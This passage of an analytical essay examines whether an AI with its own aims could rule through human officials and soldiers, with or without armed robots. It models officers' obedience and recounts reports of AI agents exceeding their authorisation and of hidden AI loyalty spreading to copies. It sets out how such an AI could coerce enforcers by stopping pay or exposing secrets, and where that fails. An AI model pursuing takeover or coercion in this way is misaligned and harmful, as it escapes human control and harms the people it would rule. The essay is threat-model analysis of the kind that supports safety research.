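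Veitch and the other authors disagree mainly about whether developers can make AI dependably obedient. Kulveit and colleagues claim the advantages of AI officials only for systems that somebody successfully controls. Veitch's doubts have some support, since OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that AI agents had exceeded their authorisation. But the two positions are more compatible than they look, because Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar allow for a coup leader who unknowingly relies on AI with hidden aims and succeeds until the AI takes power from him. He would still be insecure even though his soldiers and citizens could no longer remove him.

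### An AI acting for itself, without robots

Suppose an AI has aims of its own and tries to rule through human officials and soldiers, with no robots and no ruler above it. It can read their messages and send them orders.

This AI has some advantages over a dictator. Nobody can offer it money, a ministry or a comfortable exile. It doesn't fall ill, as Hafez al-Asad did when his brother's brigades began to look dangerous. (It may still be open to a bargain, because an AI with aims wants something, even if that is only more computers.)

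An AI watcher could also fill every watching post with copies of itself. If the copies all shared its aims, none would need another to watch it. Whether they would share them is disputed. In Forethought's scenarios, an entire AI workforce can descend from a few compromised systems and keep the same hidden loyalty. Veitch doesn't discuss copies in this sense, but he expects autonomous agents to mutate and develop unpredictably, which is hard to reconcile with lasting unity.

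Whether copies of an AI watcher would act as one may depend on their aim. Two copies that want a certain general in power share a goal, but two that each want to stay switched on would be in conflict if there were only enough electricity for one. Copies could also diverge because they would receive different information and instructions after they separated. Even if they stayed united, a trick that fooled one would probably fool them all.

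#### Orders from something with no hands

Law & Liberty's *Finding Liberty among the Despots* quotes the philosopher David Hume, who wrote that force is always on the side of the governed, so governors have "nothing to support them but opinion". He included even the most despotic and military governments. An AI without robots would be an extreme case of such a governor, because it would depend on people for every arrest.

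Such an AI could still coerce people. A human dictator can't arrest an army with his own hands either, and his physical strength adds almost nothing to his power. The orders in the obedience example don't have to come from a person. If officers are used to obeying orders that arrive on a screen, and expect their colleagues to obey them too, x is close to 1 and the AI could benefit from that as a dictator does.

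An AI can also impose some penalties without human help. A system with access to the payroll can stop an officer's pay, and one that has read his messages can expose his secrets. Suppose an officer who refuses an order automatically suffers a loss of 15 from such penalties. His total expected loss from refusing is then 15 plus 100x, so he carries out an arrest that means a loss of 20 for him if x is above 0.05. If the automatic penalties mean a loss of 25, he obeys even if no colleague would punish him. This is the strongest argument that an AI without a body could coerce enforcers, and it might be right for orders that they lose little by obeying.

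This is less convincing for worse orders. If firing on a crowd has a disutility of 60 for a soldier, the AI still needs x to be above 0.35 even with an automatic penalty of 25. The penalties also depend on other people respecting them. A quartermaster can feed a man whose pay has stopped, and a bank clerk may help him. If the AI cuts off thousands of soldiers at once, it gives them all the same grievance while they are still armed.

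The AI also needs people to keep its machines running, since data centres need electricity, cooling, spare parts and technicians. A technician who considers refusing is in much the same position as the captain, but his refusal can do more damage. The captain's refusal leaves one colonel free, while enough technicians staying at home would shut down parts of the system and lower p for everybody it was watching. The AI could spread its copies over many sites, as Veitch's point about relocation suggests, but for now each site has staff.

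It is also unclear how an AI would raise x. War on the Rocks reports Singh's finding that coups led by senior generals are more likely to succeed than those led by junior officers, because generals have more connections and influence. An AI has no academy comrades or war record. It might use a general's authority by acting through him, but he or anyone else who knew about the arrangement could reveal it. Soldiers willing to die for a president might not be willing to die for a program, and if the news became public, each soldier would know that the others had heard it.

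Without robots, an AI might hold an obedient army together for a long time. It would have much more trouble restoring obedience once officers expected one another to refuse orders, because it could detect every refusal but would have to rely on the refusers themselves to punish it.

### What armed robots would change

A robot that carries out every order doesn't weigh the cost of obeying against x. If such robots made up 25 percent of a force and punished every refusal, x could not fall below 0.25, just as with the officers who had committed too many crimes to change sides. The human majority would then carry out an order that cost them 20. So a ruler, or an AI, wouldn't have to replace even half of the army. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar reach a similar conclusion from history, noting that a few battalions have been enough for a coup when they could keep other forces from intervening.

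With robot enforcers, the regress would shrink to the people who build, arm, repair and can alter the robots. If other robots took over that work too, people could no longer threaten to refuse it, and the argument that an AI needs people to carry out its orders would fail. Someone could still hack the robots and take control of them and their weapons. Forethought warns that systems designed in a hurry by one project's AI might share vulnerabilities.

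It is hard to establish how close this is in 2026. In April 2025 the same report said that such dangers depended on AI much more advanced than existed then, and that robots would need significant technological progress to match humans at all tasks. Armies' AI systems followed instructions, and human operators were responsible for keeping within the law. The report also cites a rough estimate that running a humanoid robot cost about $18 an hour and might eventually cost less than $1. AI software has improved quickly since then, so the report's view of the software is out of date, but better software doesn't by itself produce a robot capable of physical tasks such as climbing through a window.

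There seems to be no public evidence that any government now has robots that can search a barracks, arrest officers and guard them without human operators. Armies keep their best weapons secret, so the lack of public evidence is a weaker sign that such robots don't exist than it would be for a commercial product. A handful of willing operators can already kill a deserter with drones like those used over the Russian front, but a ruler who wants to replace his enforcers also needs machines for duller work, such as guarding prisoners, loading weapons and repairing other machines. A film of a robot firing a gun shows very little about whether the robot can do these other jobs.
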